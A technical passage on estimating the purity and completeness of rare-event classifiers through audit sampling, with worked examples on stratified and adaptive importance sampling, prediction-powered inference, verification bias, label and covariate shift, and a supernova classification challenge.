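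An auditor could easily overlook this because the audit results look precise. With the equal split, the auditor finds 7 or 8 misses on average in the high-score stratum and, 95 percent of the time, none in the low-score stratum. The usual formula then gives an estimate of about 150 misses with a standard error of about 55, since a stratum with no finds adds nothing to the estimated variance. Completeness appears to be about 84 percent. But if the low-score stratum held 1,000 misses instead of 50, the auditor would still find none there 36 percent of the time and would report the same result, although true completeness would be 41 percent.

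Weighting by score therefore helps with misses that resemble the events the classifier recognises. Other misses have low scores, and the audit gives a looser upper bound on their number than a uniform sample would. An auditor should report the bound for the low-score stratum separately, so that the smaller standard error doesn't hide it.

Neyman allocation is also difficult in practice, since nobody knows the elusion of each stratum before the audit. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models. Their method samples each stratum in proportion to its size but favours items within it according to the classifier's score. They tested it on six datasets where the classifier's error rate ran from 0.44 to 18.9 percent. With 100 labels on MNIST, a set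 of handwritten digit images, its mean squared error was about a ninth of that of random sampling. With 50 labels on a breast cancer dataset, weighting by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but combining it with strata improved on random sampling by a factor of 1.65. On another set of digits, weighting alone did better than the combination.

These figures are for the overall error rate, which counts false flags and misses together. In the running example, 1,200 of the 1,400 errors are false flags, so a fairly precise estimate of the error rate would constrain completeness only weakly.

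### The best draw for a ratio

Importance sampling gives each item its own selection probability instead of one per stratum. On each of n draws, the auditor picks item i with probability q_i. If the item is an event, the draw adds 1/(nq_i) to the estimated number of events. YouTube also uses this method.

The best q_i depends on the quantity the auditor wants. Write completeness as C = X/Y, where X is the number of flagged events and Y the number of all events. If the estimates of X and Y are off by small amounts ΔX and ΔY, the estimate of C is off by about

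(ΔX − CΔY)/Y.

A flagged event contributes to both totals and a missed event only to Y, so their effects on this error are proportional to 1 − C and −C. Non-events have no effect. The auditor doesn't know in advance which items are events, but may have a rough probability p_i for each. Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, show that the variance is then approximately

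(1/nY²) Σ h_i²/q_i,

where, for completeness, h_i is (1 − C)√p_i for a flagged item and C√p_i for an unflagged one. The sum is smallest when q_i is proportional to h_i. At a completeness of 80 percent, an unflagged item should have four times the chance of a flagged item that is equally likely to be an event.

If the auditor in the running example knows only the average p_i in the flagged pool and in each of the two unflagged strata, 2,000 draws should include about 70 flagged items, 383 high-score unflagged items and 1,547 other unflagged items. The formula then gives a standard error of 16 points for the completeness estimate, compared with 28 for a uniform sample of the whole population.

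The same method works for F1, a common summary of purity and completeness. F1 equals 2F/(N₁ + F + M), which is 53 percent in the example. False flags enlarge the denominator, so the best draw for F1 also gives some weight to flagged items that are probably not events.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, calculate how much this kind of sampling can reduce the variance of estimated completeness. With uniform sampling, the variance is about C(1 − C)/(nε), where ε is the prevalence. With a perfect guide to which items are events, it is 4C²(1 − C)²/n, which does not depend on prevalence. To estimate the example's completeness with a standard error of 5 percentage points, uniform sampling needs about 64,000 checks, the division into three groups about 21,000, and a perfect guide about 41. Most of the possible saving therefore depends on having a score that identifies missed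 events much better than the example's does.

### Updating the draw during the audit

The formula for h_i contains C, which the audit is meant to measure, and p_i, which the auditor can only guess from the scores. Marchant and Rubinstein start from a guess and revise it as labels come in. This method, called adaptive importance sampling, has five steps.

1. Sort the items into bins by score (256 bins in their experiments) and use the scores to guess the share of events in each bin.
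2. Calculate the best draw from those guesses, with a small floor so that no potentially relevant item has a probability of zero.
3. Draw a small batch and label it. Weight each label by the probability in force when the draw selected it.
4. Update the estimated share of events in every bin. The model is a tree in which neighbouring bins share information, so a label in one bin also shifts the estimates for bins with similar scores.
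5. Recalculate the draw and repeat until the budget runs out, then compute the ratio from all the weighted labels.

Because step 3 uses the probability at the time of each draw, the estimates converge on the true value even though earlier labels influenced later draws.

They tested the method on seven datasets with between 20,000 and 676,267 items. Four involved deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, with 1,075 to 3,381 non-matches for every match. The others covered card fraud, car insurance claims and the sentiment of tweets. They compared the method with uniform sampling, stratified sampling in proportion to stratum size, importance sampling with fixed sampling probabilities, and OASIS, an earlier adaptive method by the same two researchers. After 2,000 labels, the new method had the lowest or joint-lowest error in estimated F1 on all but one dataset.

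On a set of product listings, uniform and stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the other methods. Uniform samples of 5,000 labels gave curves of purity against completeness that varied too much to be useful. That dataset has only about 50 matches, and such a sample would include about five of them. When the original scores were already a good guide, adaptive sampling did little better than a fixed sampling scheme. On the tweets, where the two classes are about equally common, uniform sampling was competitive.

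Classifier scores are often badly calibrated, so the share of events among items scored 0.9 may be far from 90 percent. In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) recalibrate the scores during the audit, for budgets below 300 labels. The first round labels ten items, and each later round doubles the batch. After each round they fit an isotonic regression, a curve from score to probability that never falls as the score rises, and use it to choose the next batch. The final estimate averages the estimates from the last few rounds.

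They tested this on a collection of wildlife photographs and on image classifiers trained with few labels, treating each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories as a separate rare class. On more than a million ImageNet images, the mean squared error of estimated F1 was below 0.01 with fewer than 100 labels. The method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods, including importance sampling without recalibration and simply labelling the top-scoring items. With 100 labels the standard error was about 0.07, only slightly worse than the roughly 0.055 from a random sample of 50,000 images. On a smaller set of 50,000 images, the advantage disappeared by about 300 labels, by which point the other methods had also found most of the relevant items.

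Part of this efficiency comes from drawing only from the highest-scoring items, starting with six times the number flagged and widening the range in each round. In the running example, the method would draw from 12,000 items in the first round and 36,000 in the fifth, by which time it would have used about 300 labels. The other 964,000 items would have an inclusion probability of zero. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undersample missed events, but argue that the reduction in variance far outweighs the slight bias. That was true on ImageNet, where nearly all images of a category scored high. In the running example, the method would leave out most of the 50 low-score misses and raise estimated completeness from 80 to at most 84 percent. If the low-score items contained 1,000 misses, the estimate would hardly change and would be too high by about 40 points.

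Even with a minimum sampling probability, an adaptive audit spends most of its checks where earlier labels suggested events would be. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) documents a related problem in choosing training examples for a classifier, at a prevalence of about 1 percent. When the first labelled examples left out some kinds of target text, strategies that picked the items the classifier was least sure about reinforced the gap. Discriminative active learning, which looks for items unlike those already labelled, corrected it without a significant loss of F1. An auditor can more simply reserve a fixed share of the draws for uniform sampling. If that share is 10 percent, no event can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a uniform sample of the same size, and low-score items get a known minimum of checks.

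### Poisson sampling

Importance sampling can pick the same item twice and can't guarantee that any particular item is included. Yilmaz and colleagues propose Poisson sampling, which includes each item independently with probability b_i. The auditor makes these probabilities proportional to h_i, capped at 1, so that they add up to the budget. Each audited item is then weighted by 1/b_i. An item with a probability of 1 is always audited and adds no sampling error. The number of checks varies slightly between draws, but the result is exact if the budget covers every item.

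In experiments on handwritten digits, newsgroup posts and toxic comments, Poisson sampling had lower error than importance sampling as the labelled fraction grew. The two performed alike when that fraction was very small, as it usually is in rare-event audits. In the running example, the best draw for estimating completeness wouldn't include flagged items with certainty until the budget reached about 57,000 checks.

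None of the experiments involved very rare events, and one of the recommended settings would work badly for them. To guard against overconfident scores, Yilmaz and colleagues average each predicted probability with one half, giving the prediction 90 percent of the weight. This raises every item's estimated probability of being an event to at least 5 percent. In the running example, the auditor would then check high-score unflagged items only about 7 percent more often than the others, whereas the best rate is 12 times as often.

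### Fitting curves to the scores

A few labels go much further if the auditor is willing to assume the shape of the score distributions. In 2013, Welinder, Welling and Perona, in *A Lazy Man’s Approach to Benchmarking*, modelled the scores of events with one standard curve and the scores of non-events with another, such as a normal or a gamma distribution. The histogram of all scores is then a mixture:

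(1 − p) × non-event curve + p × event curve.

The unlabelled items help to determine the mixture, and the labelled items show which of its curves describes the events. Completeness is the area under the event curve above the threshold. Purity follows from that area, the corresponding area for the non-event curve, and the prevalence p. The method draws many plausible sets of curves, uses each set to assign random labels to the unlabelled items, and calculates purity and completeness each time. The spread of the results gives an interval.

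On one set of pedestrian detections, the method closely reproduced the true curve of purity against completeness with ten labels. The other tests used a second pedestrian set, handwritten digits and satellite images, with 800 to 2,000 items each. With 20 labels, the method nearly always had a smaller error than calculating purity and completeness from the labelled items alone. The researchers also fitted eight standard distributions to 78 sets of scores, and for every set the truncated normal or the gamma was among the three best fits.

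Even the best of the eight shapes can fit poorly. In one of the digit tests, the assumed curves matched the scores poorly and the estimates were biased, although they were still better than the simple calculation at 100 labels. As labels accumulate, the simple calculation converges on the truth, but a model with the wrong shapes can stay wrong. Its intervals can also be too narrow, because they account for uncertainty about the curves' parameters but not about their form.

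Rare events make this worse, because the missed events are mixed with far more non-events. Suppose the running example contained a second group of 800 events with low scores, among 50,000 non-events. They would raise the histogram there by only 1.6 percent, and a slightly different curve for the non-events could easily account for the increase. The model's estimate of completeness would still be about 80 percent, when the true figure was 44 percent. Ten random labels would not prevent this error, since at this prevalence all ten would almost certainly be non-events.

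*Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* (2018) considers operators who investigate only items above a threshold and so never see what they missed. In its simulations, labelling outliers worked better than labelling at random and often matched an adaptive method. Poms and colleagues used its approach, with two normal curves, as a baseline. This baseline consistently underestimated F1 at low labelling budgets on the smaller ImageNet set. On the larger one, there seemed to be too little information about the tail of the scores to separate the two groups.

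### Correcting the classifier's own total

Prediction-powered inference also uses the scores of every item, but doesn't require the predictions to be right. The auditor adds up the classifier's predicted probabilities p_i over the whole pool and corrects the total by the average error found in the audit:

estimated events = Σ p_i over all N items + (N/n) Σ (y_i − p_i) over the n audited items.

If the classifier predicts 100 too many events, the second term averages −100. The estimate therefore stays unbiased even when the predictions are poor, as it does with inverse-probability weighting. For an audit with unequal probabilities, each error in the second sum is weighted by 1/π_i instead of N/n. Researchers have since tested the method on language-model judges.

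Its precision depends on how well the predictions match individual labels. If their correlation is ρ, the predictions can at best reduce the variance to 1 − ρ² times its value without them. Suppose the predictions in the running example are perfectly calibrated, at 0.75 percent for each high-score unflagged item and 0.005 percent for each of the rest. They add up to exactly 200 misses, but ρ² is only 0.005, so the standard error with 2,000 uniform checks falls only from 316 to 315. Two in three such audits find no misses, and the correction then subtracts about 200 from the predicted 200, which again leaves an estimate near zero.

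A sharper classifier helps more, if the auditor scales the correction properly. Suppose a second classifier labels 300 of the unflagged items as events, and 150 of them are. Using its predictions without scaling leaves the standard error at 316, because the 150 false positives add as much noise as the 150 correct predictions remove. Multiplying the predictions by one half, both in the total and in the correction, lowers the standard error to 250. Using predictions to decide what to check can reduce the standard error more than using them only to correct the total. If the auditor checks all 300 labeled items and uses the other 1,700 checks on the remaining items, the standard error is 171.

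Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, do both. They scale the predictions by a factor λ and sample an item more heavily when they expect a larger gap between its true loss (the penalty for a classifier's error) and its scaled prediction. They suggest setting λ to 1 for strong predictions and to one half for less reliable ones, or estimating it during the audit. The loss estimate is unbiased if λ is fixed in advance, while estimating λ introduces a bias that disappears as the number of labels grows. They report smaller errors than existing methods in regression and image classification, and intervals that reach their intended coverage with far fewer labels.

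They estimate an average loss over the pool, so an auditor who wants completeness has to apply the correction separately to the flagged and missed events and then take the ratio. They also mix a small uniform component into the sampling probabilities so that every item has some chance of being drawn. If both the screen and the second classifier give a kind of event low scores, that component is the only part of the audit likely to find it, and the 3/n limit for those items depends on how many checks come from that component.

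## Theory: what must be assumed when labels come from other data

A screen often runs on a population unlike its training data. For example, astronomers train classifiers on bright supernovae, because those are the ones with spectra, and then apply them to faint candidates. Such a classifier may sort the faint candidates badly, but a random audit still measures its performance correctly. If an auditor draws 200 items at random from those the screen currently flags and finds 80 events, purity is about 40 percent, regardless of the training data.

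Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, prove a general version of this for a pool that mixes the items of interest with unknown contaminants. Like prediction-powered inference, their method calculates totals from the scores and corrects them using the errors found in a simple random sample. The corrected totals are right on average over the possible samples, with the items and scores held fixed, so the proof requires no model of how the items or scores arose.

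The auditor needs further assumptions when the labels come from another population or from a hand-picked part of this one. Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't remove the need for these assumptions.

### When somebody chose which items to check

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the definitive test for a disease is often invasive or expensive, so doctors mostly give it to people whose screening test was positive. This makes error rates calculated only from the people who had the definitive test wrong, which medical statisticians call verification bias.

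In an example from Cronin and Vickers (2008), *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a clinic scans 500 people for cancer and finds something abnormal in 100 of them. Biopsies are done on 75 of these people and confirm cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 also have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. Among people with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a completeness of 91 percent, and wrongly flagged 25 of 60 healthy people, a false-positive rate of 42 percent.

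Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that people with the same scan result are alike whether or not they had a biopsy, and scales up each group:

cancers with abnormal scans = 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67

cancers with normal scans = 400 × 5/40 = 50

completeness = 67/(67 + 50) ≈ 57%

The corrected false-positive rate is 9 percent. The uncorrected figures made the scan appear to miss little and raise many false alarms, when nearly the opposite was true.

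This is the same calculation as F/(F + M) for random samples from the flagged and unflagged pools. Random sampling guarantees that the checked items resemble the rest, but here the analyst has to assume it. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It fails if, for example, doctors ordered biopsies for people with normal scans because of worrying symptoms.

Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26 percent had verification bias that their authors had not recognised. It also cites a review that found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

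Purity can go wrong in the same way when astronomers choose their own targets. Suppose the 2,000 flagged items in the running example consist of 500 bright ones, 70 percent of which are events, and 1,500 faint ones, 30 percent of which are. There are 350 + 450 = 800 events, so purity is 40 percent. Bright objects need less telescope time, so the astronomers take spectra of 160 bright items and only 40 faint ones. They find about 112 events among the bright items and 12 among the faint, which gives a naive purity of 124/200, or 62 percent. Weighting each group by its share of the flagged pool recovers the true figure:

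0.25 × 112/160 + 0.75 × 12/40 = 40%.

The correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because three quarters of the pool now depends on 40 spectra. The standard error is 5.5 points, about what a random audit of 80 items would give.

The 40 faint items also have to be typical of faint items. If the astronomers had picked the most promising ones, and half of those were events, the weighted estimate would be 55 percent. Dividing the faint items further by how promising they looked would help if someone had recorded that.

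If the astronomers check no faint candidates, reweighting is impossible. The faint group could contain anywhere from 0 to 1,500 events, so purity could range from 350/2,000 to 1,850/2,000, or 17.5 to 92.5 percent. More spectra of bright candidates would not narrow this range. Its width is the share of the pool that nobody could have checked, here 75 percent. An astronomer who is confident that faint candidates are no purer than bright ones could lower the upper limit to 70 percent, but the audit provides no evidence for that assumption.

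Another weakness of corrected completeness is that it depends on the few verified misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, corrected completeness would have been 77 percent. It would have been 87 percent with one cancer and 100 percent with none. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical screening test in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected completeness of 100 percent, but finding a single missed case would have reduced this to 70 percent.

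They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the disease and a tenth received the definitive test, mostly those with high screening scores. They measured the screening test by its AUC, the chance that a random person with the disease scores higher than a random person without it. Corrected estimates averaged close to the true value of 0.75, but the middle 95 percent of them ran from 0.58 to 0.86, and nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value 77 percent of the time. The study was about as precise as one that gave the definitive test to everyone in a group of 100. When 60 percent of people received the definitive test, coverage rose to 93 percent if some of them had low scores, but was 67 percent if almost all of them had high scores.

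A different bias arises when everyone gets a reference label but the labels come from different tests on each side of the threshold. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism described in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard X-ray examination of the arteries. For the other 74, the investigators relied on finding no evidence of an embolism during follow-up. Using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones raises the screen's apparent sensitivity and specificity, because the weaker test overlooks some of the events the screen missed. Begg and Greenes's correction can't fix this because it assumes every reference label is correct.

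### When the rule for choosing can be ignored

The brightness example has only two groups and a simple rule, but real follow-up decisions are messier. Essick and Farah (2026), in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt You*, describe observers deciding in the middle of the night, with incomplete information, which candidates deserve telescope time. Nobody could model that process accurately, but they show that such a model is unnecessary under certain conditions.

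Write x for the data the survey recorded about an item, d for the follow-up data, and Λ for the properties of the population, including its share of events. An item that received follow-up contributes

P(chosen | x) · p(x, d | Λ)

to the likelihood, the probability of the observed data given Λ. An item without follow-up contributes

P(not chosen | x) · p(x | Λ).

The first factor in each expression does not contain Λ, so it multiplies the likelihood by the same number for every possible population and cancels when the analyst compares populations.

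The probability of the choice cancels only if the choice of targets depends only on data that the analysis includes. Those data can include earlier follow-up results, so observers may use them to choose later targets, and several teams may use different rules without coordinating. The analyst must also keep the whole catalogue, including items that nobody followed up, and all the follow-up data, including disappointing results. If a team publishes only the spectra that confirm a supernova, the choice of what to keep depends on d, and its probability no longer cancels.

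The chance that the survey detected an item doesn't cancel either. Undetected items leave no x in the catalogue, and their number depends on Λ. For Rubin, analysts therefore still have to measure how the alert brokers, the services that filter the alert stream, select objects, but they don't have to model how observers choose among the objects the brokers pass on.

Essick and Farah tested this on 1,000 simulated catalogues of 500 detected events each. They used seven follow-up rules, including the 50 events with the largest recorded values and the 50 with the smallest. Intervals for the population's mean and spread had close to the intended coverage under all seven. Coverage departed slightly from the intended level under the rule that chose the smallest values (p = 0.02), which is not very surprising among seven tests.

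They then added contaminants in a simulation modelled on searches for stars with dark companions in data from Gaia, a space telescope. The catalogue held 1,396 candidates, and only the 100 most promising received follow-up. Stars with dark companions made up 74 percent of the followed-up candidates, 21 percent of the catalogue and 7.4 percent of the underlying population. An analysis that did not model the follow-up rule estimated the population share at 3.9 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 9.3 percent. The interval contains the true value, but the central estimate is about half of it.

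The follow-up rule in this simulation excluded 1,296 candidates from checking, just as the astronomers in the earlier example never checked faint items. The analysis still gave a fairly narrow estimate because it assumed the shapes of both groups' distributions, and these were the shapes used to generate the data. With real contaminants, the right shapes are rarely known. Essick and Farah say it is unclear how a wrong model would affect the result. They also suggest that a very flexible model of the contaminants could treat some real events as contaminants, though they note that this doesn't seem to happen in practice. When the follow-up rule can be ignored, one source of bias is removed, but the estimate for unchecked items still depends on the model.

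### Label shift

Suppose an operator measured a screen's completeness c and false-positive rate f last year and has no new labels. This year's flags can still give an estimate of prevalence if events and non-events each look the same as they did then. The flagged share g of a population with prevalence p consists of flagged events and flagged non-events:

g = cp + f(1 − p) = f + (c − f)p.

Solving for p gives

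p = (g − f)/(c − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and also called adjusted count. Purity is then cp/g. Completeness is assumed rather than estimated, because the operator has carried it over from last year.

The estimator requires c to be larger than f, which means the classifier has to be better than random guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Screens for rare events usually have a large denominator, about 0.8 in the running example, and the difficulty is in the numerator.

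The earlier fall in prevalence from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, which cut purity from 40 to about 6 percent, also lowers g from 0.2 to 0.128 percent, only just above the false-positive rate f of 0.12 percent. An operator who believed that f was 0.13 percent would estimate a prevalence of about −0.002 percent, or minus 24 events, while one who believed it was 0.11 percent would estimate 227 events, more than twice the true number. At the original prevalence, the same error of 0.01 percentage points in f changes the estimate by only about 12 percent.

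Researchers often report a negative estimate as zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this after using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the paper sets its estimate to zero whenever the judge matches fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.7 to 9 percent. To allow for this uncertainty, the study repeated the calculation 10,000 times, resampling the reviewed papers and the error rates.

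Reporting zero also hides a warning. False flags can't outnumber all flags, so if g is clearly below the supposed f, that f is probably too high for the new population. In the example, the flagged share of 0.128 percent would show that the supposed f of 0.13 percent was wrong.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the estimate. With n new items and error rates measured on m₀ known non-events and m₁ known events, it is

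[g(1 − g)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² c(1 − c)/m₁]/(c − f)².

In the running example, with a prevalence of 0.1 percent, a million new items, 100,000 known non-events and 100 known events, the standard error is about 156 events. Uncertainty about f accounts for more than three quarters of the variance. The best ratio of labels is about 87 known non-events to each known event. Lee and colleagues also give a simpler rule that uses the flagged share in place of prevalence, but it yields a ratio of 39, mainly because the flagged share is twice the prevalence.

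When a screen flags nothing, the rule of three can still give an upper limit on prevalence if the screen's completeness on that batch is known. With no flags among 1,000 randomly chosen items and a completeness of 20 percent, prevalence is probably below 0.003/0.2, or 1.5 percent. That limit would not hold if the batch contained a kind of defect that the screen never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations in which a language-model judge raised no flags, and concludes that a flagged share near zero is uninformative about the true rate of defects. That is true if the judge's completeness on that batch is unknown.

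Lee and colleagues show that several alternatives to the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which also combine old labels with new flags, fail when prevalence changes. The table applies these alternatives to the fall from 1,000 events to 100, assuming the old audit measured everything exactly.

| Method | What must not have changed | Estimated events (true number: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old prevalence | Prevalence | 1,000 |
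| Apply the old purity and elusion to the new pools | Purity and elusion | 712 |
| Add the old average error to the new flagged share, as in prediction-powered inference | Average gap between flag and label | 281 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Completeness and false-positive rate | 100 |

Prediction-powered inference is at a disadvantage here only because the labels are old. When the labelled items are a random sample from the present population, it is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove for large samples in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In the running example, though, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has 2.1 times the variance of a simple count of the events in a random audit of the whole population, and the unscaled prediction-powered estimate has 1.4 times. Only the prediction-powered estimate with the best scaling improves on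 the count, reducing the variance by about a third. Lee and colleagues similarly find that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when prevalence is near one half.

This all depends on c and f staying constant, which often isn't realistic. A company that fixes its model's most obvious failures lowers prevalence, but the failures that remain are subtler and the screen may catch fewer of them. If completeness fell from 80 to 40 percent as prevalence fell, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be 50 events instead of 100. The error rates also have to suit the quantity being estimated. Dobi and colleagues point out that if posts with many views or high risk scores are harder to label, rates from a conveniently chosen validation set will misstate the correction for Pinterest's prevalence by views.

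An operator can partly test for label shift by comparing the number of events estimated at more than one threshold. The stricter threshold described earlier, which keeps 1,000 of the 2,000 flags, has a completeness of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent. If prevalence falls to 0.01 percent and nothing else changes, the screen should flag about 460 items at that threshold and 1,281 at the original one. If it flags 700 at the stricter threshold and still flags 1,281 at the original, the estimates are 500 and 100 events, so something besides prevalence has changed. Matching estimates are weaker evidence, because a fall in completeness by the same factor at both thresholds would make both estimates too low by the same amount.

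### Covariate shift

Covariate shift changes only the mix of features, so the analyst can make the labelled items represent the target population by weighting them. Let p_S(x) be the share of labelled items with features x, p_T(x) the share of target items with those features, and P(x) the chance that such an item is an event. The share of events in the target is

Σ p_T(x) P(x) = Σ p_S(x) · [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] · P(x).

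The right-hand side is an average over the labelled items, each weighted by the density ratio w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

Suppose the 160 bright and 40 faint labels now come from an earlier survey, and the target is the current flagged pool, which is one quarter bright. Bright labels get a weight of 0.25/0.80 = 0.3125 and faint ones 0.75/0.20 = 3.75. The weighted number of events is 112 × 0.3125 + 12 × 3.75 = 80, which is 40 percent of the weighted total of 200, as in the earlier correction.

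With dozens of features, the analyst can't estimate p_S and p_T by counting. A simpler approach is to put the labelled and target items together and train a classifier to tell them apart. Its output is an estimate of the propensity score e(x), the chance that an item with features x belongs to the labelled set. With n_S labelled and n_T target items,

w(x) = (n_S/n_T) · (1 − e(x))/e(x).

For bright items e is 160/660, and for faint ones 40/1,540, which gives the same two weights.

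The weights are very sensitive to small propensities. If the true value is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, the weight is twice what it should be, and one badly estimated item can dominate the result. For this reason Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Learning*, use the propensity score only to sort items into groups. They prove that, under covariate shift, labelled and target items with the same propensity have the same joint distribution of features and labels. They use this to train a separate classifier in each group, with supernovae as one application, but it works for estimating purity too:

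1. Estimate e(x) for every labelled and target item.
2. Divide the items into five strata by e(x), each with a fifth of the combined items.
3. Within each stratum, check that labelled and target items have similar features.
4. Calculate purity from the labelled items in each stratum, and average the results, weighting each by the stratum's share of the target pool.

Autenrieth and colleagues chose five strata because Cochran found in 1968 that five groups remove at least 90 percent of the bias for many continuous distributions. Items within a stratum still differ somewhat, so a little bias remains, but the estimates are more stable. If a stratum has too few labelled items, they add some from neighbouring strata, which increases the bias.

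Weighting and stratification both need overlap, meaning that every kind of item in the target must have some chance of being in the labelled set (e(x) > 0). Kinds of item that occur only in the labelled set do no harm, because they get a weight of zero. If nobody has labelled any faint items, e(x) is zero for three quarters of the target, the weight there is undefined, and purity could again be anywhere from 17.5 to 92.5 percent. This problem may go unnoticed, because a fitted classifier usually returns a small positive propensity even for items unlike anything in the labelled set. Counting the labelled items in the lowest-propensity stratum is a better check, because the estimate for that whole part of the target depends on those labels, even if there are only three.

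An audit of flagged items alone leaves the whole unflagged pool outside the overlap, so weighting can't make it estimate completeness.

The features must also include everything that affects both whether an item has a label and whether it is an event. In Sako and colleagues' survey, weighting by brightness alone would not correct for the team's preference for likely Type Ia supernovae. Adding the colours and light-curve shapes the team based its judgement on might correct for most of it.

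The label shift and covariate shift assumptions can give very different estimates from the same flags. Suppose the running example's screen flags 1,281 of this month's million items instead of 2,000. Under label shift, the estimate is 100 events. Under covariate shift, with the flag as the only feature, purity and elusion stay the same and the estimate is 712, as in the table above. The number of flags can't show which assumption is right, but a small random audit of flagged items can, because 50 of them should contain about 3 events under label shift and about 20 under covariate shift.

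### Concept shift

Unlabelled items show how common each set of features is, but not what proportion of items with those features are events. Collecting more of them doesn't narrow this down, because the same unlabelled population is compatible with any such proportion. If a company redefines an unsafe reply, for example, the purity and completeness of its screen can change while the replies, scores and flags stay the same. Monitoring software may detect a shift in the features, but that doesn't show how many of the unfamiliar items are events. Detecting concept shift without new labels requires an extra assumption about how the labels relate to the features.

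A new kind of event can greatly reduce completeness without much visible change. Suppose 500 such events join the running example's million items. They look mostly like ordinary non-events, and the screen flags 10 percent of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Flagged items | 2,000 | 2,050 |
| Flagged events | 800 | 850 |
| Missed events | 200 | 650 |
| Purity | 40% | 41% |
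| Completeness | 80% | 57% |
| Elusion | 0.020% | 0.065% |

The number of flags rises by 50, which is about as much as a count of 2,000 varies by chance. An audit of 200 flagged items has a standard error of 3.5 points, so it couldn't detect a rise of 1.5 points in purity. Checking every flagged item would measure the rise exactly, but the screen would appear to have improved slightly.

The corrections for other kinds of shift don't help. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, using the old completeness and false-positive rate, gives about 1,060 events instead of 1,500. Because the mix of features has barely changed, density-ratio weights would be close to 1 and would reproduce the old completeness of 80 percent.

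Random checks of unflagged items can reveal the change, but only if there are many of them. With 2,000 checks, the chance of finding no misses falls from 67 to 27 percent, so finding none or finding at least one would be unsurprising both before and after the change. With 20,000 checks, the auditor would find about 13 misses on average instead of 4, which is usually enough of a difference to notice. An audit that samples high-scoring items more heavily could need even more checks if the new events score as low as ordinary non-events.

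User complaints, a screen built differently or a deliberate search may turn up examples of the new kind much sooner. The operator can run the original screen on those examples and learn that it flags few of them, although they may not be typical. The examples also don't show how many such events the population contains, so estimating overall completeness still requires random checks below the threshold.

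## Controlled tests: simulated surveys and simulated judges with known truth

In a real survey most of the true labels are missing, so nobody can say how far an estimate is from the truth. In a controlled test, the designer simulates the items or collects items that all have reliable labels, then hides most of the labels and compares each estimate with the right answer.

Such a test covers only the shifts that its designer built in. For example, Autenrieth and colleagues took 467,710 galaxies with precisely measured redshifts (the stretching of light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates distance). They picked a target sample with probabilities that depended only on brightness. Brightness was one of the recorded features, so covariate shift held exactly, which astronomers cannot guarantee in a real survey.

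### The supernova challenge

In 2010 Kessler and colleagues released simulated data modelled on the Dark Energy Survey and invited astronomers to identify the Type Ia supernovae without using spectra. Each object came with light curves (brightness over time) in four colour bands. The organisers revealed the types of a small training set, chosen by simulating which objects a 4-metre and an 8-metre telescope could have observed well enough for a spectrum, so it favoured bright objects. Ten teams submitted 13 entries. None was clearly the best, and the unrepresentative training set caused problems for all of them.

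Revsbech, Trotta and van Dyk (2017), in *STACCATO*, measured how much a biased labelled sample distorts estimates of purity and completeness. Their version of the data has 1,217 labelled supernovae, 70 percent of them Type Ia, and 16,113 unlabelled ones, 22 percent of them Type Ia. They trained the same classifier once on the biased sample and once on 1,200 supernovae drawn at random. Both times they estimated its purity and completeness from the labelled supernovae, then compared the estimates with the true values.

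| Labels used | Estimated purity | True purity | Estimated completeness | True completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 97% | 57% | 97% | 88% |
| Random | 88% | 87% | 86% | 86% |

The classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Each labelled object got votes only from trees trained without it. This guards against overfitting but doesn't correct the bias, because the held-out objects were just as bright as the others.

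The change in prevalence explains less than half of the 40-point error in purity. On the biased labels, the published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7 percent. With that rate and the completeness unchanged, the fall in prevalence from 70 to 22 percent would have lowered purity only to about 80 percent. The rest of the drop came from the classifier, whose false-positive rate rose to about 19 percent on the unlabelled objects. Label shift was therefore the wrong assumption, and the Rogan-Gladen estimator, with error rates from the biased labels, would have put the Type Ia share at about 30 percent instead of 22.

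A random audit of 200 flagged objects would have estimated purity much better than the 1,217 biased labels did, typically putting it between about 50 and 64 percent.

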